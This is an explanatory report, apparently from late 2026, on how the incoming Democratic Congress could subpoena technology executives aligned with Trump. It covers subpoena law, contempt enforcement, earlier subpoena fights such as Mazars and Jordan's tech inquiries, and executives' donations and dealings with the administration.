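# The Prospect of Congressional Subpoenas of Trump-Aligned Technology Executives After the 2026 Midterms

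## How Congress compels documents and testimony from companies

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. They took at least 260 of the 435 House seats, with runoffs pending in two Louisiana districts, and flipped nine Republican Senate seats, giving them 56 of 100. When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, they will take over its committees and gain the power to issue subpoenas, legally binding orders to hand over documents or testify. Republicans chair the committees until then, and as of early December 2026 the incoming majority has issued no subpoenas.

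Technology executives who gave money to President Donald Trump, advised him or backed him in public are high on the list of people members of Congress say they want to question. Members also want internal company papers on artificial intelligence and on data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running tracker of such statements, and by November 24 its headings ranged from data centers and Nvidia's chips to Elon Musk's companies. These are statements of intent, and whether they produce any documents depends on rules and court decisions much older than the AI industry.

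### The expected chairs

Four committees matter most here. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform has the widest reach, because House rules let it investigate any subject, even one that belongs to another committee. Robert Garcia of California is its ranking member, the minority party's leader on the committee. Jamie Raskin of Maryland is the ranking member of House Judiciary, which handles antitrust law, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the ranking member of House Energy and Commerce, which handles telecommunications, consumer protection and much of energy policy. In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is the ranking member of the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, including those on AI chips.

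None of the four chairs a committee yet. Ranking members normally become chairs when their party wins, but the party can choose someone else, and House Democrats passed over longer-serving colleagues when they picked Garcia in June 2025. Garcia looks the most likely of the four to become a chair, and *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump* (Skinner, 2026) describes him as poised to do so. *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (CBS News, 2026) reports that members from the state are in line to lead committees in both chambers, which is consistent with Warren becoming a chair. Raskin and Pallone are expected to become chairs because of the posts they hold now. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Warren will also chair the Senate Democrats' Steering Committee, but that party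 post carries no subpoena power.

A company's refusal to comply eventually goes to the floor of the chamber, and Democratic leaders will largely control what reaches the floor. House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for speaker in November, and the full House votes in January (PBS News, *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first*, 2026). Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as their leader again on December 1, reportedly by 38 votes to 12 (Rosenberg, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises 'Economic Populism'*, 2026).

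### From a letter to an order

Lawmakers can ask a company for information in several ways, most of which are not legally binding. A company may lawfully ignore a letter request, which is a written demand for answers or records. Ranking members usually have few other options because they cannot issue subpoenas alone. In *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, Rapallo (2026) complained that Democrats had argued about how hard to fight Trump without being specific about the oversight tools a minority has. Few of those tools apply to private companies. For example, a federal statute lets any seven members of House Oversight request information from executive agencies, but no equivalent statute covers companies.

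In November, Garcia wrote to 12 people close to Trump ahead of the investigations he plans, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026). The recipients don't have to answer in December, but a subpoena could demand answers to the same questions in February, which is a reason to answer some of them early.

A preservation letter asks a company to keep records that an investigation may later demand. The letter is not an order, but federal law makes it a crime to corruptly destroy records to keep them out of a congressional proceeding, even if the proceeding has not begun. A company that has received a preservation letter will struggle to claim afterwards that it did not know anyone would want the files.

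In a transcribed interview, committee members or staff question a witness on the record, usually in private and often without a subpoena. The witness can decline to attend or to answer a question, but cannot legally lie, even when not under oath, because the general statute on false statements covers congressional investigations. Hendrix and Jackson noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to give a transcribed interview to three House committees on December 1. A deposition is similar, except that the witness testifies under oath and usually under subpoena.

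A subpoena for documents names the records, sets a return date and typically goes to the company's chief executive or whoever has custody of the files. It covers existing emails, contracts and internal studies, but does not require the company to write new analyses. A subpoena for testimony orders a named person to appear at a deposition or hearing. Committees tend to want the documents first because an executive can more easily give vague answers if his questioners don't have them. Companies willing to cooperate sometimes ask for a "friendly" subpoena so they can show a business partner or a court that the law compelled the disclosure. A nondisclosure agreement is a private contract and does not excuse anyone from complying.

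Anyone who receives a valid subpoena has a legal duty to obey it unless a privilege or other legal justification applies, Garvey (2021), an attorney at the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee. He added that without a way to compel compliance, a subpoena becomes "a formalized request".

### Who may issue a subpoena, and when

House rules let every standing committee and subcommittee issue subpoenas by majority vote, and allow a committee to delegate that power to its chair. Most committees have done so in recent Congresses. A chair with that authority can sign a subpoena without a vote and over the minority's objections, though some committees require notice to the ranking member.

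The Senate's standing rules also give each committee subpoena power, but the committees' own rules differ more. Many require either the ranking member's consent or a committee vote. With a majority of seats on each committee, Democrats can win such a vote, so the requirement leads to delay and some publicity more than it limits their control.

Neither chamber can start issuing subpoenas on the morning of January 3. The House dissolves at the end of each Congress, so the new one has to elect a speaker, adopt rules, and elect committee chairs and members. Each committee then meets to adopt its own rules, including any delegation of subpoena power. After the last two changes of party control, in 2019 and 2023, the Oversight Committee held that meeting in the final days of January. In *Congress has a weapon against Trump he may have forgotten about*, Hartmann (2026) reports that Garcia intends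 to subpoena the attorney general on his first day. He could do so if the House gives him interim authority in its opening rules resolution, as it did in January 2021 for a few investigations already under way. Otherwise he would have to wait some weeks after the swearing-in for subpoena power.

The Senate is a continuing body and keeps its rules, but it needs an organizing resolution to change its committees' members and chairs, and a minority can delay that resolution. In 2021, Republicans kept their committee chairs for two weeks after Democrats took control, while party leaders negotiated the resolution's terms.

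### The limits courts have set

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court has derived the power to investigate from the power to legislate. The Court therefore requires an inquiry to have a legislative purpose, meaning a connection to possible lawmaking. A company that wants to resist a subpoena will usually look first for a way to argue that this purpose is missing.

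A company can argue that a subpoena serves no legislative purpose. That argument succeeded in *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881), when the Supreme Court sided with a businessman whom the House had jailed for withholding the records of a real estate partnership. The Court said the House was trying to resolve a matter that belonged to the bankruptcy courts. The argument has seldom worked since *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). In that case, the Senate was investigating the Justice Department's performance under a former attorney general, and it had his brother, an Ohio banker, arrested for ignoring two subpoenas. The Court upheld the arrest and called the power of inquiry "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function". The Senate did not have to point to a bill, because it was enough that Congress could legislate on the subject and that the information would help.

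*Watkins v. United States* (1957) set an outer limit on Congress's power to compel testimony. A labor organizer had told the House Un-American Activities Committee about himself but refused to name people who had left the communist movement. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It said that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure" and that a witness who risks prison must be able to tell how a question relates to the inquiry. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, a 5–4 majority upheld the conviction of a former college instructor who had refused to answer the same committee's questions about Communist Party membership. The majority held that the government's interest outweighed his First Amendment claim and declined to examine the lawmakers' motives.

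*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) is the most important case for a company deciding how to respond to a subpoena. A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed an antiwar group's bank records, and the group sued to stop it. The Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects lawmakers from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the suit. It also said that an inquiry can be legitimate even if it doesn't lead to legislation, since research sometimes turns up nothing useful. A company therefore cannot normally sue a committee to block a subpoena. To contest one, it has to refuse to comply and raise its objections when somebody tries to enforce the subpoena. If the committee instead seeks the records from a third party, such as a bank, the person concerned can try suing the record holder.

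Most of the demands that technology companies face would easily pass these tests, because Congress can plainly legislate on electricity supply, AI safety testing or chip exports. An order for an executive's private messages about why he supported Trump would be harder to defend, although Congress can also legislate on campaign finance. Incoming members have spoken carelessly about their plans. *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Garcia's post "LAWYER UP" and Representative Analilia Mejia's promise to toss out subpoenas "like Mardi Gras beads". They were referring mainly to administration officials, but a company's lawyers would still quote them. That should achieve little under the reasoning of *Barenblatt* and *Eastland*. A court might be stricter today, though the closer scrutiny required by *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) covers a president's personal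 papers and not company records in general.

The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give Congress testimony that could incriminate him, but it does not protect corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee with custody of company records cannot withhold them even if they would incriminate him personally. An executive may therefore refuse to answer incriminating questions while his company has to hand over his emails. Congress can compel his testimony with a court order granting immunity, which bars prosecutors from using that testimony against him. A committee needs a two-thirds vote to request the order, so Democrats would probably need some Republican support.

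Attorney-client privilege offers less certain protection. Committees have long maintained that it is judge-made law that binds courts, and that it applies in Congress only when the chair agrees to respect it. Company lawyers dispute this and can cite a passage in *Mazars* where the Supreme Court said that recipients of congressional subpoenas keep such privileges. The passage was not necessary to the decision, and the Court has never settled the question. In practice, companies list the documents they withhold and bargain over them.

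Trade secrets have even weaker protection, since no rule lets a company withhold them from Congress. In *FTC v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington said that judges must presume committees will handle such material responsibly. If a member reads a secret into the record, the Speech or Debate Clause blocks a lawsuit against the member. This may be the most worrying gap in the law for an AI developer with unreleased models. Companies usually address it by negotiating redactions or a room where staff can read the papers but not copy them.

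### Three means of enforcement

Refusal to comply with a valid subpoena is contempt of Congress. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey 2017) explains that Congress can respond to coerce compliance, punish the refusal or remove an obstruction. These aims call for different measures, and punishing the refusal does not necessarily produce the documents.

Criminal contempt punishes willful refusal to comply with a congressional subpoena. Section 192 of Title 2 of the US Code makes such a refusal a misdemeanor with a prison term of one to twelve months. General sentencing law now sets the maximum fine at $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for an organization. The fine is trivial for a large technology company, so the threat of prosecution mainly affects the executive named in the subpoena. Following a lawyer's advice offers little protection, because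 the appeals court in Washington held in *Licavoli v. United States* (1961) that a deliberate refusal is willful even when counsel recommended it.

Under Section 194, the committee reports the refusal, the full chamber votes, and the presiding officer certifies the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, "whose duty it shall be" to bring it before a grand jury. The Justice Department has long held that it may still decline to do so. In 2014 the House held Lois Lerner, a former tax official, in contempt, and nearly eleven months later the US attorney declined to present her case. The president can also pardon the offense. An administration friendly to a company can therefore prevent a prosecution.

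The House still uses contempt against private people. In September 2026 it voted to hold the investor Leon Black in contempt for defying two subpoenas in its inquiry into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (ABC News, *House votes to hold Leon Black in contempt of Congress*, 2026). Black had given the Oversight Committee an interview on June 26 but would not appear for a deposition. The vote left prosecution to the Justice Department (Berger, *House holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress*, 2026).

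The House or Senate can file a civil suit asking a judge to order a company to comply with a subpoena. If the company disobeys the order, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose daily fines that grow until it complies. The Justice Department cannot block such a suit. The Senate has had a statute for these suits since 1978, which excludes most disputes with executive officials but clearly covers private companies. The House has no equivalent. It authorizes each suit separately, by a floor vote or through a five-member group of party leaders in which the majority has three votes, and it relies on the federal courts' general jurisdiction. Courts have not settled whether that gives the House a right to sue. In the House's case against Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, an appeals panel ruled in 2020 that it did not. The full court set that ruling aside, and the parties settled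 before it could decide.

The Senate has a better statute than the House, but it needs more votes to act. A resolution authorizing a suit or certifying a criminal case can be filibustered, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Democrats have 56, so four Republicans would have to join them. Chris Van Hollen, who according to Stanton had argued for changing how the filibuster works, lost his challenge to Schumer for the leadership. In the House a simple majority is enough, and Democrats could lose 42 members and still have 218 votes.

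Congress can also enforce a subpoena on its own through its inherent contempt power, which lets a chamber send its sergeant-at-arms to arrest a person, try him before its members and detain him. *McGrain* arose from such an arrest. The Senate last used the power in the mid-1930s, against a lawyer, William MacCracken, and an airline executive, after subpoenaed papers on airmail contracts were removed. Each received a ten-day sentence. Neither chamber has used the power since. Hartmann's column urges Democrats to revive it because the Justice Department will not prosecute Trump's allies. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey 2019) lists a revival among the options for enforcing subpoenas against executive officials and warns that several such proposals may raise constitutional concerns.

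Detaining a private executive would cause less conflict with the president than detaining an official, but the executive would ask a judge for release within hours and could benefit from the publicity. Neither chamber has a settled precedent for fining someone outside Congress, though fines look easier than detention. In July 2024, a Republican-controlled House rejected, by 210 votes to 204, a proposal to fine Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day.

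### A refusal, step by step

Suppose a data center developer with no federal contracts refuses to hand over its agreements with power companies. This is about as simple as such disputes get, because the company has no government business to lose, the White House's November order on federal contractors does not apply to it, and it cannot claim executive privilege, which belongs to the president. The dates below are estimates from earlier cases and assume that the company never gives in.

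| Stage | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Committee organizes | Late January 2027 | January or early February 2027 |
| Document subpoena, two to four weeks to comply | February 2027 | February or March 2027 |
| Objections and bargaining | March to June 2027 | March to summer 2027 |
| Committee and floor votes | July to September 2027 | Fall 2027 |
| First ruling in a civil suit | Mid to late 2028 | Early to mid 2028 |
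| Appeals | Into 2029 | Second half of 2028 |

Most such disputes end in bargaining. The company objects that the demand is too broad, delivers some harmless documents, and offers to show others in private. The committee threatens contempt. *House Committees Threaten ActBlue With Contempt Charge* (Lucas, 2026) reports that three Republican-controlled House committees made that threat in June 2026 against ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, over hundreds of subpoenaed documents. After threatening contempt, chairs often accept a partial delivery because they want usable material before the next election.

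If the developer keeps refusing to comply, the House can vote on contempt by September. In Black's case, less than twelve weeks passed between his interview and the contempt vote. The Justice Department can also move quickly when it is willing to prosecute. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, was a private citizen when he refused a House subpoena in 2021. He was indicted three weeks after the House vote, and a jury convicted him ten months after the subpoena. Trump's Justice Department would be more likely to refuse to prosecute or not respond.

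The best guide to a civil suit is the Senate's case against Backpage, a classified advertising website. A subcommittee subpoenaed its documents in October 2015. The Senate voted 96 to 0 the following March to authorize a suit, and a judge ordered compliance in August, about ten months after the subpoena. The Supreme Court refused to halt the order in September 2016. But nobody filibustered, and the company had almost no allies in Washington. A developer with allies in the Senate might never face a suit there. If the House sued, the developer could spend a year or more disputing the House's right to sue before any judge considered its power contracts. The McGahn dispute lasted from April 2019 until he testified in June 2021, though the president's lawyers supported him for most of that time.

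House subpoenas issued in the 120th Congress lapse when it ends on January 3, 2029. The next House can issue new ones and continue the investigation if the same party still holds the majority and still wants to pursue it. A Senate suit can continue into the next Congress if the committee certifies to the court that it still wants the documents. Any House detention would have to end when the House adjourns for good, under a rule dating to *Anderson v. Dunn* (1821).

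Prosecutors can act on a criminal referral after the Congress that made it has ended. They generally have five years to bring a charge, and Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so his successor's Justice Department would have until early 2032 to charge an executive who refused a subpoena in March 2027. For an executive counting on the current administration's protection, that may be a stronger reason to comply than anything the House can do in 2027.

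## House subpoenas of banks and technology companies, 2019 to 2025

Since 2019, House majorities of both parties have subpoenaed large companies while investigating a president of the other party. Some companies were already sending documents when the subpoena arrived. The committee waited almost three and a half years in the slowest case that produced any. The law was much the same each time, and the delay depended mostly on whether someone with money and a strong motive went to court.

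### Trump's financial records

In April 2019, three months after Democrats took over the House, three committees issued four subpoenas for the financial records of Trump, his children and his businesses. None went to Trump. On April 11 the Financial Services Committee subpoenaed Deutsche Bank, Trump's longtime main lender, and Capital One. The Intelligence Committee sent Deutsche Bank an identical demand the same day. Four days later the Oversight Committee subpoenaed Mazars, Trump's accounting firm.

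The committees subpoenaed a broad range of Deutsche Bank's records from 2010 onward, including account activity, tax returns, statements of net worth and anything the bank had flagged as suspicious. Oversight subpoenaed Mazars for financial statements, source documents and communications with Trump or his companies from 2011 through 2018. To justify the subpoenas, Financial Services cited possible laws on money laundering, Intelligence cited foreign interference in elections, and Oversight cited ethics and disclosure rules for presidents.

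Neither Mazars nor the banks took a position on whether the subpoenas were lawful. Trump, his children and his businesses sued the companies to stop them from complying. They lost in both trial courts within six weeks and lost both appeals almost entirely by the end of the year. But the Supreme Court put those rulings on hold while it considered the case, so the committees still had no documents.

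### The test in *Trump v. Mazars*

On July 9, 2020, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* by seven votes to two, rejecting both sides' arguments. Trump wanted the demanding standard that courts had applied to Richard Nixon's White House tapes. The Court declined because that standard protects confidential deliberations inside the executive branch, and Trump had not claimed executive privilege over his private papers. The House wanted the ordinary test of legislative purpose. The Court thought that test would leave no real limit, since a president's medical records could relate to health reform and his school transcripts to education reform. At oral argument, the House had been unable to name any type of information that the test would protect.

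The Court told judges to weigh four considerations when Congress seeks a president's personal information:

1. Whether the legislative purpose justifies involving the president at all. Congress may not use his papers if other sources could reasonably provide what it needs, and it may not treat him as a "case study" for general legislation.
2. Whether the subpoena is any broader than Congress's objective reasonably requires.
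3. How good the evidence of a legislative purpose is. Detailed evidence counts for more, especially when Congress is considering laws about the presidency itself.
4. How heavily the subpoena burdens the president, given that a rival branch is imposing the burden and may gain from it.

The test applies even when someone else holds the president's papers. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, Congress could avoid it by going to his bank or email provider. But the test exists because of the separation of powers, so it does not cover a technology company's own records. The Court said that subpoenas for a president's information "differ markedly" from those it had reviewed in *Barenblatt* and *Eastland*, and it left those precedents in place. A subpoena for a data center developer's contract with a power company is therefore subject to the ordinary test, while a subpoena for Trump's bank statements is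 subject to the stricter one.

Some of the records that Democrats may want involve both Trump and a company or its executives. An executive's private messages to Trump belong to the executive as much as to the president, and a company's record of a payment to a Trump business describes both parties' affairs. The Court did not say how to classify such material. Trump would have an obvious reason to sue to block a subpoena for it, and the company could then wait for the outcome without refusing to comply.

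The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *How Former President Trump's Tangles with Committees Have Weakened Congress's Investigative Powers*, argued that the decision would also have wide implications for investigations of private parties. Company lawyers can borrow the decision's language about narrow demands and detailed evidence. A court seems less likely to apply the four considerations to a company's own files, because the majority tied them so closely to the presidency. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that Congress has no power to issue a legislative subpoena for anyone's private, nonofficial documents. That rule would end most of the inquiries now planned into technology companies, but no other justice joined his opinion.

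### What the committees received

The decision sent both cases back to the lower courts. The original subpoenas lapsed with the old Congress in January 2021, and the Oversight Committee reissued the one to Mazars the following month. Trump had left office by then, but the federal appeals court in Washington still applied the new test, according to its opinion, published by Tax Notes. In July 2022, the court upheld a narrower version of the subpoena.

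The parties settled at the end of August 2022. *White House for Sale* (2024), a staff report by House Oversight Democrats, dates the agreement to August 29, while a court filing quoted in Blitzer's *Trump reaches settlement agreement over financial records with House committee, accounting firm* (2022) gives August 30. Under the agreement, Mazars and its lawyers decided for themselves which documents fell within the narrowed subpoena, according to Han's *Parties Reach Agreement in Mazars Case* (2022). The judge dismissed the suit on September 12, and Mazars began delivering documents that month, 41 months after the first subpoena.

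Mazars delivered documents for about four months. Republicans took over the House in January 2023, and on January 19 a lawyer for Trump told Mazars's counsel that he understood the committee had "no interest in forcing Mazars to complete" the deliveries. The new chair, James Comer, later said he hadn't known "who or what Mazars was". The court stopped supervising the agreement in July 2023. In January 2024, Raskin, by then the committee's ranking member, asked Comer for a new subpoena (Raskin, 2024).

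The staff report found that Trump's businesses had received at least $7.8 million from 20 foreign governments while he was president. That total covered only four of his more than 500 businesses, mostly for two years. The report called the payments violations of the Constitution's ban on accepting money from foreign states without Congress's consent. Trump's lawyers had long argued that the ban doesn't cover ordinary commercial payments, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

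The subpoena contributed less to that total than the years of litigation might suggest. House Oversight Democrats (2024) attributed about $5.4 million, more than two-thirds of the total, to rent that a Chinese state-owned bank paid at Trump Tower. Mazars had produced no ledgers for the building, so they estimated the rent from a public debt prospectus filed with securities regulators. The Mazars papers did reveal details that no public filing would have, such as a $77,456 check from Kuwait's embassy for a banquet at Trump's Washington hotel.

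The bank subpoenas seem to have produced even less. In May 2021 Trump and House Democrats told a judge they were close to a deal, as Van Voris (2021) reported in *Trump nears deal with House Democrats on Deutsche Bank subpoenas*. No deal became public. Trump dropped the suit in January 2023 because the new Republican House had not reissued the subpoenas, according to Law360. There is no public sign that either bank gave the committees his records.

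A bank can also comply before its customer has time to object. The House committee investigating the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol subpoenaed JPMorgan Chase for the records of Taylor Budowich, a Trump spokesman, who sued too late to stop the bank from handing them over. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the judge ruled he had no jurisdiction to order Congress to return documents it had already received.

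### Jordan and the five technology companies

Democrats could repeat, almost to the week, the timetable that Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, followed when he became chair of House Judiciary in January 2023. In December 2022, while still the ranking member, he wrote to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft asking for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, meaning decisions to remove or limit users' posts. On February 15, 2023, he subpoenaed all five chief executives. His office said the companies had not "adequately complied" with the earlier requests, according to The Daily Wire's *Jim Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech Executives In Collusion Investigation*.

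The subpoenas set a deadline of March 23, according to CBS News' *House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan subpoenas big tech CEOs*. None of the companies sued. Microsoft and Meta said they had already begun producing documents, Rappler reported.

By July, Meta said it had delivered more than 53,000 pages and made nearly a dozen current and former employees available to the committee. Jordan complained that too few of the documents were internal and said he wanted to see what Meta's employees had told one another about government pressure. He scheduled a committee vote for July 27 on holding Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in contempt. After Meta handed over more internal documents, Jordan postponed the vote and said contempt remained possible, but the vote never took place.

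Jordan began publishing the emails the same day. In one 2021 exchange, a Meta vice president attributed the removal of posts calling COVID-19 man-made partly to pressure from the administration. A few lines like these helped Jordan's case more than the number of pages produced, and he got them only after threatening contempt. In April 2024, 14 months after the subpoenas, the committee was still asking all five companies for documents, this time about their latest contacts with the executive branch, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Demands Documents of Renewed Big Tech and FBI Outreach* (2024). In May, it used emails from Meta, YouTube and Amazon in a long report.

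On August 26, 2024, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months over COVID-19 content, including humor and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not been more outspoken about it, but said the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. Two months earlier, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court had rejected a lawsuit over similar contacts because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked the restrictions on their posts to government pressure. Jordan therefore had good evidence that officials had pressured companies, but much weaker evidence that the pressure had determined the companies' decisions.

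### The demands of 2025

Jordan subpoenaed Alphabet again on March 6, 2025 about the Biden administration. In September, Alphabet's lawyers sent him a letter with a similar account of pressure over COVID-19 posts, and said that YouTube would let some banned creators apply to return. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) argued that the lawyers for Google and Meta knew Republicans would take such letters as victories, although the letters signaled something very different. That seems fair as a warning about how to read them, because companies word voluntary letters more carefully than the old emails they wrote without a committee in mind.

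Jordan issued a second, friendlier set of subpoenas in late February 2025, demanding eight companies' communications with foreign governments about content rules. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X. By March 2026, OpenAI, Reddit and xAI were also under subpoena. The companies had by then produced thousands of documents, according to the committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The committee said the subpoenas were necessary so that companies could disclose the material without foreign interference. It also called them "continuing in nature", meaning they covered new messages as well as old ones.

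The demands most closely related to AI were much weaker. On March 13, 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, asking whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI systems. He asked for five years of communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called the demands subpoenas, but the House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, a running list of its correspondence, describes them as letters, so the companies were free to ignore them.

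Neither the committee nor the companies appear to have published any answers. The committee's list shows no further demand on the subject through July 2026, though the list is incomplete and omits the original subpoenas to OpenAI and Reddit. Jordan could escalate quickly when he wanted to. He wrote to eight health insurers about fraud in December 2025 and followed up with subpoenas eight weeks later. He may have lost interest in the AI letters because Biden was out of office and a friendly administration held the government's records of the correspondence.

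### Speed, resistance and yield

| Demand | Resistance | Speed | Known yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazars, 2019 | Trump sued | 41 months to first documents | Partial records of three properties |
| Deutsche Bank and Capital One, 2019 | Trump sued | Suit dropped after 45 months | No Trump records known |
| Five technology companies, 2023 | Dispute over internal emails | Meta and Microsoft had already begun | Over 53,000 pages from Meta in five months |
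| Alphabet, March 2025 | No lawsuit | Letter after six months | Account of government pressure |
| Foreign content rules, 2025 | No lawsuit | Within about a year | Thousands of documents |
| Letters to 16 AI companies, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing published |

Judging by the table, a committee in 2027 can probably expect some documents within months if it requests a company's own records. Records that Trump can describe as his information could take longer than the new House's two-year term. A chair should use separate subpoenas for the two so that a lawsuit over one doesn't delay the other.

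A company cannot easily copy Trump's tactics, because they depended on someone else holding the records. A data center developer could try them if a committee sought records from its power supplier, but the JPMorgan case shows that the developer would need to learn of the request and act before the supplier handed over the records.

Democrats would probably meet more resistance from technology companies than Jordan did in 2023. Meta's emails mostly embarrassed the Biden administration, and Zuckerberg's letter let him blame the government ten weeks before an election that Trump might win. The papers Democrats want would more often embarrass the companies or a president who will still be in office. Trump's White House has also issued an order on federal contractors that gives some companies a financial reason to resist that they did not have when Jordan sent his subpoenas.

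## Technology executives' dealings with the Trump administration, 2024 to 2026

Democrats want to know whether technology companies and their executives got favorable government decisions in return for giving Trump money or support. *Corporate America's Trump trap* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article published four days before the midterms, lists the dealings they plan to examine. Most of its figures agree with filings and original reports, though several need qualifying.

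A donation followed by a benefit does not prove an exchange. Large companies always want something from the federal government, so almost any gift from one will come near the time of a decision it likes. Federal bribery law requires proof that someone gave or sought the money to influence an official act. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), an extortion case, the Supreme Court required an explicit promise when the money is a campaign contribution. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it held that arranging a meeting is not in itself an official act. A congressional committee doesn't have to prove a crime, and it could propose laws against gifts that are legal today. But to show that a company bought a decision, the committee needs evidence of why the official made that decision.

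### The inauguration and MAGA Inc.

Trump's second inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the previous record. Its April 2025 filing listed donations of $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Tim Cook of Apple each gave $1 million of their own money.

The companies wanted lighter regulation of AI, and several wanted relief from federal antitrust suits. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but the Republican platform had promised that in July 2024, before any of these gifts. The antitrust suits continued. Meta gave its $1 million and agreed in January 2025 to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspended accounts, but the Federal Trade Commission, which wanted to break up the company, still took it to trial in April. The administration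 did not give way, and Meta won in November when a judge ruled in its favor.

Companies often donate to inaugurations regardless of who wins, and Google and Microsoft donated to Biden's in 2021. Custom explains Meta's donation less well, because Meta gave nothing in 2017 or 2021. Altman said he wanted to help Trump keep the United States ahead in AI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, which may raise unlimited sums but may not give them to candidates. OpenAI wanted federal rules to replace state AI laws, and in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws. But Trump had already called for a single federal standard in July, before the donation. Brockman has said his political giving serves OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity.

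Federal contractors are barred from giving to super PACs, but their executives are not. Campaign finance filings therefore identify the donor but don't show whether the donor's company had any part in the decision.

### Musk's campaign money

Basu says Musk put $445 million into Republican super PACs in the 2026 cycle. *Elon Musk contributes at least $445.77 mn to Republican-aligned groups* (The New Indian Express, 2026) gives a similar total, based on Federal Election Commission data available on October 29. That total covers donations since 2025 to both super PACs and other political organizations. About $216 million went to America PAC, Musk's own super PAC, and $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republican Senate candidates.

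Most of the money came between July and mid-October 2026, when Musk gave more than $276 million, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). A spokesman for his super PAC confirmed the figure and said the money gave Republicans "a fighting chance to defy history". Musk had said in May 2025 that he had done enough political spending.

Musk's companies depend on federal launch contracts and need approval from several regulators. But his 2026 political donations went mainly to congressional races, so they are weaker evidence of a bargain with Trump than a gift to Trump's own super PAC would be. Trump still had an interest in the outcome of those races, because a Republican Congress would not have investigated him.

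Trump drew the clearest public link between Musk's politics and his contracts. In June 2025, after Musk attacked his tax and spending bill, Trump posted that ending Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be the easiest way to save billions of dollars. He didn't carry out the threat, and the two men later reconciled. On October 8, 2026, four days before the $276 million became public, Trump presented Musk with the National Medal of Science. The 2025 post suggests that Trump saw the contracts as leverage, but it is not evidence that Musk made his later donations to protect them.

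### Musk's months in government

Musk worked for the White House from January to May 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows 130 days of work a year. Basu calls him the head of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting program, and Trump described him similarly. But a White House official told a court in February 2025 that Musk was a senior adviser with no formal authority over DOGE. Investigators would have to establish which decisions he made before they could ask whether he made them to benefit his companies.

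The contracts from that period provide little evidence of favoritism. In April 2025 the Space Force awarded SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, an estimated $5.9 billion for 28 military launches. It had opened the competition under Biden, and it also awarded $5.4 billion to United Launch Alliance and $2.4 billion to Blue Origin. In July, after Musk had left the administration, his AI company xAI received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling.

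Regulation looks like a more promising subject for investigators. DOGE made cuts at agencies that oversaw Musk's companies, including the highway safety regulator, which was examining Tesla's driver-assistance software. In April 2025, Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee estimated that, when Trump took office, Musk's companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal investigations and other actions. This is an estimate of what Musk stood to gain and does not show that he interfered in any case. Musk said that SpaceX's staff, not he, sought the company's contracts. The White House said he would stay out of matters where he had a conflict, but it did not publish his financial disclosure.

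### The White House ballroom

Trump announced in July 2025 that he and private donors would pay for a ballroom at the White House, now estimated to cost $400 million. The $333 million figure comes from a confidential spreadsheet that The Washington Post obtained and published on October 15, 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25 million for Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post reports* (2026) noted that the news agency had not verified it, and the White House would not release information about the donors.

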